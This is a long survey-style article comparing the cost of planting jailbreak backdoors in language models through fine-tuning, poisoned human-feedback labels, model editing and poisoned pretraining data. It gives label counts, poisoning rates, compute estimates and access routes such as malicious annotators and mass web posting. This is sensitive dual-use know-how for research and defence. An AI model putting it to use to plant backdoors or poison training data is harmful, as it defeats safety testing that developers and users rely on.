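# What it costs to plant a jailbreak backdoor: fine-tuning, data poisoning and model editing compared

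## What a jailbreak backdoor is and how its cost is counted

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, then give it safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is any way of getting round those refusals. A jailbreak backdoor is a hidden change to the model that makes it comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a secret word or pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger the model still refuses, so ordinary testing will probably not reveal the backdoor.

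*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) introduced the universal form of the attack, in which one trigger unlocks answers to any harmful request, including requests that never occurred in training. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker three objectives. The backdoor should work reliably on harmful prompts that contain the trigger, leave refusals and ordinary performance unchanged when the trigger is absent, and survive later safety training and other defences. Many attacks fail to persist. In the paper's tests on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download and change), a defence cut an earlier backdoor's success rate from 97.1% to 14.4%. The resources needed to plant a backdoor are therefore not necessarily enough to plant one that lasts.

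### Related attacks

A jailbreak backdoor is stored in a model's weights, whereas a jailbreak prompt works at the moment of use and leaves the weights unchanged. *Patcher* (2026) makes this distinction and notes that automated searches for jailbreak prompts typically need a lot of computation for each query, unless a prompt found on one model also works on another. An attacker who plants a backdoor does the work once and then only has to include the trigger in each later prompt. A jailbreak prompt can also become a backdoor trigger. In *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on examples that contained jailbreak prompts. The tuned model was most harmful when the jailbreak appeared again at test time and changed little under normal prompting.

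Many older backdoors force one fixed output. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, includes a case where the trigger makes the model give a set refusal to any question. A jailbreak backdoor is harder to achieve because each harmful request needs a different answer. Chen, Zhang and Pei (2025), in *Injecting Universal Jailbreak Backdoors into LLMs in Minutes*, found that existing editing methods could make a model open its reply with agreement but often failed to produce the harmful content that should follow. Rando and Tramèr likewise found universal jailbreak backdoors much harder to plant with common techniques. The ease of planting a fixed-output backdoor is therefore weak evidence that a jailbreak backdoor is easy to plant.

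Safety removal makes a model stop refusing altogether, with no trigger. Zhang and colleagues treat it separately from backdoors because it involves no secret condition. A trigger is useful when other people will test or use the model and the attacker wants them to believe it is safe. For someone who wants a malicious model for private use, safety removal takes less work, because there is nobody to deceive and so no need to preserve any refusals.

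### Three routes into the weights

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. The attacker assembles examples that tie the trigger to compliance, usually with others that keep refusals in place when the trigger is absent, and trains the model on them. The attacker pays for the computation and normally needs the weights. However, some companies sell fine-tuning of closed models, as the GPT-4 experiment shows. The company then runs the training on its own hardware for a fee and sees the data. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheaper and now very common variant, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* gives the intuition that a fine-tuning dataset holds far less information than the model's weights, so using all of them to record the change seems wasteful.

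Data poisoning means placing malicious examples in data on which someone else will train a model. The attacker needs a way into the data but doesn't need access to the weights. In Rando and Tramèr's version, the attacker is an annotator whom the developer employs to rate answers. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) mentions public instruction sets, crowd workers and user interactions as other ways in. The developer pays for the training, but the attacker doesn't control the rest of the data, the choice of model or the training method, and results vary. Muhamed and colleagues tested three backdoor settings on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed within each setting, and success ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples they used. An attacker can improve the odds with trial runs, but then has to pay for some of the computing.

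Model editing changes chosen weights with a computed update instead of a training run. Researchers developed it to correct facts in a model, such as the name of a capital city. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, classes the access this requires as white-box, meaning the attacker can read and change the model's internals. That rules out closed models, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The attacker pays for the computation, which can look small. Chen and colleagues report an edit that took 15.64 seconds, not counting preparation.

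Researchers do not distinguish consistently between fine-tuning, data poisoning and model editing. Li and colleagues use "data poisoning" for any attack that trains on malicious examples, even where the attacker controls the whole training process, and they rate its practicality as high because it needs only the training data. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) counts fine-tuning on poisoned data as a way of editing the model. Who runs the training matters more for comparing costs. To use the same malicious examples, an attacker who runs the training needs a rented processor, while one who does not needs a job as an annotator.

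### The items of cost

The usual unit of compute is the GPU-hour, one graphics processor running for one hour. Multiplying wall-clock time, the time from start to finish, by the number of processors gives the GPU-hours. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), for instance, reports about two hours of wall-clock time on Nvidia A100 processors for each combination of task, scenario and model. That is about two GPU-hours if one processor did the work and sixteen if eight shared it. An old processor also does less arithmetic in an hour than a new one, so comparing times requires knowing which processor was used.

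A training run cannot start without enough memory. Full fine-tuning has to store the weights, a gradient for each weight (the direction in which to change it) and, with the usual optimiser, two running averages for each weight. For 8 billion parameters, at two bytes for each weight and gradient and four for each average, that takes 96 gigabytes before any text is processed. A common version of Nvidia's H100 processor has 80 gigabytes. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) reports that full fine-tuning of the 8-billion-parameter Llama did not fit on one H100, so the experiments used a 3-billion-parameter model. LoRA avoids most of this memory use because only the weights it adds need gradients and averages.

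Data and labour are harder to quantify. Someone has to write or collect the examples, check them, and test the result. Published datasets remove much of this work. Rando and Tramèr judged fresh human ratings too costly for their study and altered an open dataset instead. Access can't be measured in hours. Open weights are free to download, but attackers may be unable to get the access they need to alter a developer's training data, whatever they spend. An attacker who wants other people to use the backdoored model must also distribute it, through a model-sharing site or a paid service.

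Setup cost is work done once per model or method before the first attack, and published times often omit it. The clearest measurements come from editing harmless facts. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced the editing method MEMIT, describes collecting statistics from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text so that an edit disturbs the model's other knowledge as little as possible. Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, put this step at 44 million tokens for each edited layer. On one Nvidia A6000, it took 36 hours in total for a 6-billion-parameter model and about 40 for a 7-billion-parameter one. They then showed that less than 0.4% of those tokens gives comparable edits, which cuts the time to minutes.

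In *SAFETYEDIT*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) state that every editing method in their line of work on backdoors, including their own, has one-time prerequisites that its reported time excludes. They report 41.59 seconds for one fitting run, which doesn't include loading the model, preparing the targets, evaluating the result or searching for settings that suit each model. Comparing such a figure with the full duration of a fine-tuning run makes editing look faster than it is. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) compares direct edits with fine-tuning runs that peaked at 11.59 and 13.43 GiB of memory, but does not claim that editing uses less total compute.

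### What the time buys

The time an attack takes should be reported with its success rate, since a quick attack may achieve nothing. The success rate is the share of harmful test prompts with which the model complies, and it needs to be measured both with and without the trigger. Both rates need to be compared with the clean model's, because some models often comply with harmful prompts before any attack.

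In the BackdoorLLM benchmark, Li and colleagues planted jailbreak backdoors in several models by LoRA fine-tuning, with consistent training settings. The table gives their results for the simplest trigger design, a single word, rounded to whole percentages.

| Model | Clean, without trigger | Clean, with trigger | Backdoored, without trigger | Backdoored, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 21 | 26 | 35 | 88 |
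| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 11 | 16 | 9 | 91 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 34 | 32 | 37 | 87 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 84 | 83 | 58 | 90 |

The attacks raised compliance by different amounts, although the last column makes all four look equally successful. The clean Mistral model already complied with 83% of the harmful prompts, so the attack added about 7 percentage points, compared with 62 on the Llama-2 model of nearly the same size. The two runs must have used similar amounts of compute. The third column shows that Llama-2-7B also became 14 points more compliant without the trigger, which can give the backdoor away to anyone who compares the model with the original. The 13-billion-parameter model comes nearest to the definition of a jailbreak backdoor because it refused about as often as before until the trigger appeared.

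Compliance is also weaker evidence of a working backdoor than it seems, because a model may agree to help and then produce something vague, off the subject or useless. Ke and colleagues used several measures to score replies from a Llama-3.1-8B model carrying Chen and colleagues' backdoor. A classifier of apparent compliance counted 94% of the replies as successes, while a classifier of harmful content counted 50%. A third measure, which rates how specific and convincing a reply is, gave an average of 5.0 out of 100 with the trigger and 6.1 without it, so the trigger did not improve the replies on that measure. These results don't settle how well the attack works, because Ke and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, used a model that was not in Chen and colleagues' main experiments, and cut replies off at 192 tokens. They do show that the same backdoor, planted in the same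 number of seconds, can seem nearly perfect or a failure depending on the measure.

### Estimating the computation

Where a paper gives no time, or gives one for unfamiliar hardware, a simple estimate fills the gap. When a token passes through the network, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, counts its computation in this way. A forward pass, in which the model only reads or produces text, therefore needs about two operations per parameter per token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. It costs about twice as much as the forward pass, as *CWM* (2025) explains, because the computer must find gradients for both the weights and the inputs of every layer. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of tokens processed, the standard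 estimates, which *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) sets out, are:

forward pass: operations ≈ 2 × N × D

training: operations ≈ 6 × N × D

If training goes over the dataset three times, D is three times the dataset's size. The training time is the number of operations divided by the number of useful operations the hardware performs per second.

Training a model of 8 billion parameters on 100,000 tokens of text, which is about 500 examples of 200 tokens each, takes 6 × 8,000,000,000 × 100,000 = 4.8 × 10¹⁵ operations. If one processor delivers 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about a third of the A100's theoretical peak in 16-bit arithmetic, the run takes 48 seconds. With 10 million tokens, a hundred times as much text, it takes 80 minutes.

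| Work on an 8-billion-parameter model | 100,000 tokens | 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass only (2N per token) | 16 seconds | 27 minutes |
| LoRA fine-tuning (about 4N per token) | 32 seconds | 53 minutes |
| Full fine-tuning (6N per token) | 48 seconds | 80 minutes |

The row for LoRA follows from the same reasoning. The original weights stay fixed and need no gradients of their own, which removes about a third of the work. Hugging Face's practical guide, *LoRA Without Regret*, likewise puts LoRA at about 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning. Other corrections raise the estimate. To save memory, many training programs discard intermediate results and compute them again, which adds an extra forward pass, as *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) notes. The total is then about 8N per token, or 64 seconds in the small example.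 The formula also ignores part of the work of attention, the mechanism by which tokens use information from earlier ones. In a model of this size, that part adds a percent or two for texts of a thousand tokens, and more for long documents.

The setup times that Gupta and colleagues measured can be used to check the formula, since collecting statistics consists mostly of forward passes. For 44 million tokens and 7 billion parameters, the formula gives about 6.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, which would take 1.7 hours at the assumed speed of 10¹⁴ operations a second. The measured time was 8 hours per layer, so the real speed was about 2 × 10¹³ operations a second, and the assumed speed was nearly five times too high for that card and program. Gupta and colleagues report 1.5, 6 and 8 hours per layer for models of about 1.5, 6 and 7 billion parameters, which is close to the straight line that the formula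 predicts. The estimate is therefore a fair guide to how computing time grows with model size, but the number of hours it gives can be several times too low.

Once an attacker has chosen a model and a processor, training time depends mostly on the amount of data. Training time also grows in proportion to model size, but the eight models that Zhang and colleagues attacked span only a factor of ten, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, while the two datasets in the example differ by a factor of a hundred. Backdoor fine-tuning is quick mainly because its datasets are small, but it can still take hours if the attacker has to repeat it many times. Muhamed and colleagues' search for a strong set of poisoned examples uses a few hundred rounds of fine-tuning and testing. At 48 seconds each, 300 fine-tuning runs take four hours on one processor, not counting the testing.

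## Poisoned human feedback: the attacker mislabels and the developer pays for training

### From labels to behaviour

In Rando and Tramèr's attack, the company that employs the malicious annotator uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It first fine-tunes a model on example conversations so that it answers in a usable form. The model then writes two answers to the same prompt, and a human annotator picks the less harmful one. Each pick is a preference label. Annotators can't rate every answer the model will ever give, so the company trains a reward model, a second network that gives an answer a score, to predict their picks. The usual loss (the quantity that training reduces) for one pair is:

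loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here r is the score, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises above the other's. If an annotator swaps the two answers, training with the same formula moves the scores in the opposite direction.

In the last stage, the language model writes new answers and the reward model scores them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the language model to write answers that score higher, with a penalty for changing too much from the model it started as.

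The attacker can only write harmful prompts that contain the trigger and mark the more harmful answer as the better one. The language model writes the answers, and in the last stage the reward model rates them. The backdoor therefore has to survive two rounds of training. First, the reward model has to learn to reverse its scores when the trigger is present. Then, during PPO, the language model has to produce enough harmful answers to triggered prompts for the high scores to reinforce them. If it rarely produces any, the backdoor stays in the reward model and never reaches users.

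### The results at each stage

Rando and Tramèr simulated the malicious annotator with a public dataset from Anthropic. They added a trigger to a random subset of the harmlessness data and swapped the labels on those examples. They used Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. To test a reward model, they measured how often it scored the safer answer higher in about 2,200 test pairs.

| Share of labels poisoned | Number of labels | 7B accuracy with trigger (%) | 13B accuracy with trigger (%) |
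|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.3 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% | 212 | 42.5 | 45.1 |
| 1% | about 425 | 42.3 | 42.0 |
| 3% | about 1,280 | 38.2 | 29.5 |
| 4% | about 1,700 | 30.4 | 31.4 |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 28.2 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 4,253 | 27.2 | 28.4 |

The paper's main result is that poisoning 0.5% of the labels cut the reward model's accuracy with the trigger from 75% to 44%, which matches the average of the two models. Accuracy without the trigger hardly changed at any poisoning rate, so a routine test of the reward model would show nothing wrong.

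The paper prints counts only for the smallest and largest poisoned sets, 212 and 4,253 labels. In one place it gives the smallest as 0.05%, which must be a misprint for 0.5%, since 4,253 labels are 10%. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, used the same data and confirm the total of 42,537 pairs, of which 0.05% would be only 21. A 5% set would be roughly 2,100 labels.

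The 212 labels were not enough to backdoor the language model. With one pass of PPO, the trigger began to produce harmful answers at a poisoning rate of 5%, for both model sizes, and the effect was stronger at 10%. The reward model accuracies in the table may explain why the lower rate failed. At 0.5%, the smaller reward model favoured the harmful answer in only 57.5% of triggered pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing, which is a weak signal for PPO. At 5%, it favoured the harmful answer in 71.8% of them, about as often as the clean model had favoured the harmless one. More poisoned labels also put more triggered prompts into the PPO stage, because the developer in this scenario reuses the same prompts there.

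Two variations worked with 3% of the labels poisoned, or about 1,280 labels. One added a second pass of PPO, but the backdoor was weaker than with 5% poisoned and a single pass. The other poisoned only prompts about one harmful topic, and its backdoor had limited effect on other topics.

Rando and Tramèr used a clean reward model to score replies to 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger. The scores show that the trigger made replies more harmful, but they can't be compared with the success rates in the BackdoorLLM benchmark because the researchers don't report what share of harmful prompts the final models complied with. Their published samples also show that a successful backdoor could produce very little text. Some triggered replies from the models with 10% poisoning consist of two words of agreement. Without the trigger, the same models answered some harmful prompts with only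 an ellipsis. The researchers released their poisoned models, which Chen and colleagues later compared with an edited one.

### The annotator's bill

The annotator has to write about 2,100 harmful prompts and choose the wrong answer for each. The paper gives no labelling times or rates of pay. Assuming three minutes for each prompt and label, the work takes about 106 hours, or a little under three working weeks, and the developer pays the annotator's wages.

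Access is harder to get. If twenty annotators contribute equally, each supplies 5% of the labels, but if there are two hundred, an attacker needs nine accomplices or an unusually large share of the work to reach 5%. Rando and Tramèr say that 5% might be impractical. Their scenario also has no quality checks and lets the same person write the prompt and rate the answers, as Anthropic's procedure did. They point out that a developer could give those two jobs to different people, which would prevent annotators who only rate answers from putting a trigger in the prompt.

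Checking the data afterwards is less promising. The data includes harmful prompts on purpose, to teach the model to refuse them, so their presence isn't evidence of poisoning. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried several automatic filters, most of them developed for image classifiers, and none reliably detected examples that had been chosen at random for poisoning.

The annotator also can't know whether 2,100 labels will be enough. Muhamed and colleagues found that success can vary enormously with the choice of examples, and an annotator can't test that choice without running the developer's training.

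### The pipeline's bill

Someone who runs the whole process pays for at least three training stages. Rando and Tramèr don't report the type of processor or the hours used. They only thank the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, for the use of its computing cluster. The formulas from the previous section give a rough estimate of the computation for one stage, training the reward model. If an average conversation has 200 tokens, one pass over both answers in 42,537 pairs comes to 17 million tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter reward model on them takes about two hours on one processor at 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

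PPO processes fewer tokens but needs more computation per token. A standard set-up runs four models: the language model, a frozen copy of it for the penalty, the reward model, and a value model that predicts the score an answer will get. Forward passes through all four, plus training for the language model and the value model, take about 20N operations per token, where N is the size of each model. One pass over the prompts takes about 3.3 hours. The two stages together need a little over five GPU-hours, not counting the initial fine-tuning. A real run could easily take several times as long, because generating text one token at a time uses the processor inefficiently.

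Memory is a greater obstacle than time. The two models in training take 168 gigabytes at 12 bytes per parameter, and the two frozen ones take another 28, so training needs at least three 80-gigabyte processors. LoRA reduces the memory needed. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, used it to run PPO on models of up to 8 billion parameters with two H100s, but they don't report how many hours it took either.

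The research also required more training than a single run. Rando and Tramèr's appendix lists results for 25 reward models with their main trigger. Training those models at the same assumed speed would take about 60 hours, before any PPO. Rando and Tramèr also describe RLHF as brittle and had to adjust its settings to stop models from producing useless text.

The developer pays this second bill and would have paid it without any attack. An attacker who could afford it would have little reason to mislabel data, because whoever runs the training has the weights and can fine-tune the backdoor in directly. Mislabeling as an annotator makes sense only for someone who wants to corrupt someone else's model.

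### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a simpler way to train on the same labels. It keeps the loss shown earlier but has no separate reward model. In place of the score r it uses:

β × log(probability of the answer under the model in training ÷ its probability under the starting model)

The constant β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Each label now acts directly on the language model, so the backdoor has to survive only one round of training instead of two.

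Even so, Pathmanathan and colleagues found that poisoned examples chosen at random had to make up about 4% to 5% of the data, much as with PPO. Their better-known figure of 0.5% applies to examples selected for their likely influence on training. To find these, they trained a clean model, used it to rank the whole dataset, and poisoned the top-ranked examples. On Llama-2-7B, poisoning 0.5% of the data this way gave an average harmfulness rating of 3.42 out of 5 after five passes over the data, compared with 3.43 for 4% chosen at random. On their other measure, the selected examples did somewhat worse than the random 4%.

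Selecting the most influential examples saves the attacker about 1,500 labels, but it requires the full dataset, a training run on clean data, and knowledge of which model the developer will use. An ordinary annotator probably has none of these. The model matters because the most influential examples for Llama-2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral or Gemma, two other open-weight models, although Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top examples. The selected examples were also easier to catch, since one filter removed about 60% of them.

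Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried to remove the model's safety behavior by flipping labels without adding a trigger. Even when they selected which examples to flip, they had to flip about 25% of the data. Safety removal is easier than planting a backdoor for someone who holds the weights, but an annotator has to mislabel several times as much data for it as for a backdoor. A likely reason is that correct labels on similar prompts contradict the false ones, while hardly any correctly labeled examples contain the trigger.

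More recent results for DPO are mixed. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned randomly chosen examples from the same harmlessness data. On a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the attack succeeded 92.8% of the time with 1.5% of the pairs poisoned, and 100% of the time with 2%. That is about 640 and 850 labels if they used the full set, well under half of what Rando and Tramèr needed. However, the scoring is generous because a reply that merely offers to help counts as compliance.

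*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* reports much lower success rates despite heavier poisoning. With 10% of the pairs poisoned, DPO gave success rates of 30% on a Pythia model and 7% on a Qwen model. Both models favoured the attacker's answer in about 99% of the poisoned training pairs, but they seldom wrote such answers to new prompts. DPO rewards a gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, and training can widen that gap while the preferred answer remains unlikely. The two studies differ in models, data and training method, so they don't give a single figure for how many labels an attacker must poison, but a few hundred may not always be enough.

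### Poison in more than one dataset

Sanderson and colleagues also cast some doubt on the 5% figure for PPO. When they poisoned only the preference data, the attack's success rate stayed near zero even with 5% of it poisoned. After they also poisoned the examples for the initial fine-tuning, the attack worked on the larger models, but the smallest Qwen model still resisted it.

Rando and Tramèr did the initial fine-tuning on the answers that annotators had chosen, so the false labels affected that stage too. They say they did this for simplicity and that the attack also works when that stage uses clean data. The later experiments suggest that this may not hold for other models or training methods. If it doesn't, an annotator's attack succeeds only if the developer uses the same labels in both stages or the annotator can also poison a second dataset.

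The attacker needs to poison few examples in the second dataset. Sanderson and colleagues' fine-tuning set contained 4,500 refusals, and replacing 2% of them, or 90 examples, with harmful answers to triggered prompts gave a success rate above 90% before preference training. Clean DPO or clean PPO then reduced it to almost nothing. With DPO, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preference pairs gave a 100% success rate on the smallest model. They describe this as the same total amount of poisoning as 1.5% of the pairs alone, but the datasets differ in size. If they used all the harmlessness pairs, the split attack takes about 450 examples instead of about 640, but the attacker needs access to both datasets.

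### Feedback from ordinary users

Many companies also train on the ratings that users give in a chat window, so an attacker would need only an account to gain access. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested an attacker who could only write prompts and vote on the replies. They planted false facts and insecure coding habits in a 7-billion-parameter model, using a training method that learns from single votes. In multiple-choice tests on invented financial news, 100 poisoned examples had a measurable effect. The model picked the false answer 34% of the time before the attack and 73% of the time after it, even with 100 clean examples for every poisoned one.

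They conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. Rando and Tramèr concluded nearly the opposite from their runs with two passes of PPO. The difference determines how many more labels the annotator must falsify as the dataset grows. On a dataset ten times as large, a fixed share of 5% means 21,000 false labels, while a fixed number would still be about 2,100. Neither experiment settles this for jailbreak backdoors trained in through human feedback, since one planted no jailbreak and the other used only one dataset size.

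The attack was also much weaker outside multiple choice. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions, the model wrote insecure code in 60% of cases. False facts appeared only with far more poisoned data, in 16% of answers when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were malicious. With DPO, the model chose the false answer in only 11% of multiple-choice tests. A jailbreak would be harder to plant because users can only vote for answers the model gives, and a model with safety training rarely gives the harmful answers an attacker would want to reward.

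### Lower bounds and missing labels

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), a theoretical paper, derives upper and lower bounds on how many falsely labeled examples an attacker would need to add to a DPO dataset.

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, consider an annotator who can change labels but not prompts or answers. They treat finding the smallest set of flips as an optimisation problem and use the solution to reduce the number of flips in an existing attack that flips 5% of the labels. They count an attack as successful when training ends close to a chosen set of parameters, which does not test whether a jailbreak works.

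On two public datasets this removed between 8% and 30% of the flips. The attack was meant to make replies longer, but on the model where the method removed the most flips (30.4%), the increase in length fell by about half. On a third dataset, with only 3,820 examples, it removed none. The method needs access to the labelled data, and Kusaka and colleagues did not test it on a backdoor, so it doesn't establish the minimum number of flips a backdoor needs. At most it suggests that a well-informed attacker could succeed with somewhat fewer flipped labels than the experiments used.

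Some training stages use no human preferences, so an attacker cannot poison them by mislabelling, whatever they are willing to spend. Sanderson and colleagues give the example of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and a fixed rule scores them. Fixed rules suit tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Harmlessness is harder to reduce to a rule, so a developer who uses GRPO for reasoning may still depend on human labels for safety training.

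## Poisoned pretraining data: few documents, but no control over the training run

Developers take much of the text for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from the public web. Anyone can publish a page there, so an attacker doesn't first have to get a job with the developer, as a malicious annotator does. The developer may later train a model on the page without anyone reading it. But the attacker can't control whether the page is used in training or what the developer does to the model afterwards.

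### The 250-document study

The best-known figure for how much text such an attack needs comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The standard runs used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing, so the smallest model saw 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. For the two smaller sizes, the researchers also tried half and twice the standard amount. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the data and trained three models for every combination, 72 in all.

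The backdoor was meant to make the model produce random text after the trigger. An attack counted as successful if it raised the text's perplexity, which is high when tokens are improbable given the ones before them, by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at all four model sizes, but with 100 the attack failed at every size. Charts in Anthropic's own account of the study show that the effect on the two larger models was slight until they had been trained on 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and then grew quickly. If more than half of an attacker's 250 documents never reach the training run, the rest may therefore have no effect.

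None of the 72 models carried a jailbreak backdoor. A model that has only been pretrained has not learned to refuse, so it will continue a harmful text with or without a trigger. To test a jailbreak backdoor, the researchers would have had to finish pretraining each model and then add instruction and safety training, whereas they could check for gibberish at any point during pretraining. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for backdoors that bypass safety guardrails.

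The formula from the first section gives about 2 × 10²² operations for training one 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens, which is 56,000 GPU-hours at 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Training all 72 models takes about 700,000 GPU-hours. In a real attack the developer pays for the training, but the attacker can't afford a trial run and has to get the documents right the first time.

### A fixed count and a fixed percentage

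The experiments on human feedback gave conflicting results on whether an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned examples or a fixed share of the data. Earlier studies of pretraining had assumed a fixed share, which would make larger datasets harder to poison. The table compares the two assumptions for the smallest and largest standard datasets in the study, using its average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.

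| What the attack requires | Documents in 12 billion tokens | Documents in 260 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed count of 250 | 250 | 250 |
| A fixed share of 0.0035% | 250 | about 5,400 |
| A fixed share of 0.1% | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |

An attacker could backdoor the largest model with 250 documents, although they made up only 0.00016% of its data. In the smaller dataset, 250 documents make up 0.0035% of the tokens. Matching that share in the largest model's data would take about 5,400 documents.

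One possible reason is that more clean data dilutes the poison while larger models learn from fewer examples, and the two effects cancel. The runs with half and twice the usual data help separate these effects because they change the amount of data but not the model size. Attack success still depended on the number of poisoned documents, though these runs covered only a fourfold range of dataset sizes. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and planted a backdoor that switches from English to German. They varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%, and again the number of poisoned samples mattered most.

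These results support the claim that planting a simple behaviour takes a fixed number of poisoned documents in models of up to 13 billion parameters. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a 500-billion-parameter model needs 10 trillion training tokens, almost forty times the largest dataset in the study. The study did not test whether 250 documents would still be enough at that size.

### Harmful compliance, planted during fine-tuning

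In separate experiments, Souly and colleagues planted jailbreak backdoors by poisoning fine-tuning data rather than pretraining data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mixture of harmless conversations, refusals of harmful requests, and harmful answers to requests that contained the trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples they needed. One model, trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests with the trigger and none without it.

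They also fitted a formula to the Llama results, in which n is the size of the dataset and b is the number of poisoned examples:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

As b grows, 0.86^b shrinks towards zero, and n stops mattering. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the b needed for the same success rate by only three or four. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so this one is only a summary of their data.

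GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's paid service, needed more poisoned examples than Llama. The reason is unclear because OpenAI does not publish how the service trains models.

These experiments come closer to a jailbreak backdoor than the pretraining runs do, but they require different access. The attacker has to add examples to a fine-tuning dataset, perhaps as a contractor who helps to write it, and the researchers note that the feasibility of this is less well studied. The attack was also easier because no safety training followed. When the researchers put the poisoned examples first, the success rate fell to nearly zero after a further 100,000 clean examples.

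### The sixty-dollar estimate

The price usually quoted for placing data comes from an older study of image datasets. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned images, for $60 a year at 2023 prices. In LAION-400M, that share is about 41,000 images. For $1,000, the attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M. The researchers poisoned neither dataset and found no sign that anyone else had.

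The price was low because these datasets were lists of web addresses, and each user downloaded the images afresh, so a picture could change after the maintainers had listed it. After the researchers' warning, six datasets, including LAION-400M, began to publish a hash for each image, a short code that no longer matches if the file changes. The most popular download program can now check these hashes and discard any image that differs. However, this also discards many harmless images. Of 3.3 million images in one older collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals, mostly because of innocent changes such as resizing. Three datasets that appeared after the paper's first version still came without hashes.

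The $60 price doesn't apply to the text that language models learn from. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as the source of three widely used text collections. Common Crawl stores copies, so changing a page after it has been crawled doesn't change the archived copy. Wikipedia also distributes copies. Carlini and colleagues estimated, without giving a price, that a malicious editor could have got changes into 6.5% of the English articles in these copies if the only obstacle were the usual reversal of bad edits. They expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below that share.

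### From a web page to a training set

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (July 2026) gives a newer estimate for text that accounts for losses before training. It puts the chance that a planted text reaches the final training set at 0.13%, so getting 250 documents in takes about 192,000 attempts. At one minute each, posting them by hand would take 3,200 hours, or eighty working weeks. The paper describes such numbers as feasible for automated posting and allows for up to a million attempts in case the true odds are worse. Most of the filtering did not depend on content. About 7% of ordinary texts of the kind studied survived the filters, and adversarial texts survived at about the same rate.

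The attacker would probably not learn how many documents got through. Even if the average is 250, the actual number could be much lower, because the attempts are not independent. A developer who drops a whole website or adds a filter that recognises the poison can remove most of the documents at once. A jailbreak backdoor may be easier to filter than gibberish or false facts, since its documents contain harmful answers, which some developers screen out as toxic text.

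There is little evidence from actual use. Tools that generate poisoned text and code for crawlers to collect are public, but *Anti-AI in the Wild* notes that nobody had previously measured what happens to their output. In the online discussions it examined, people in four threads doubted that the output reaches training data, while one thread contained a claim that it does.

Anthropic also argues that its own result, which lowers the required number of documents to 250, helps attackers less than it seems to, because getting their data included at all was already a bigger obstacle than the exact number of documents they could insert.

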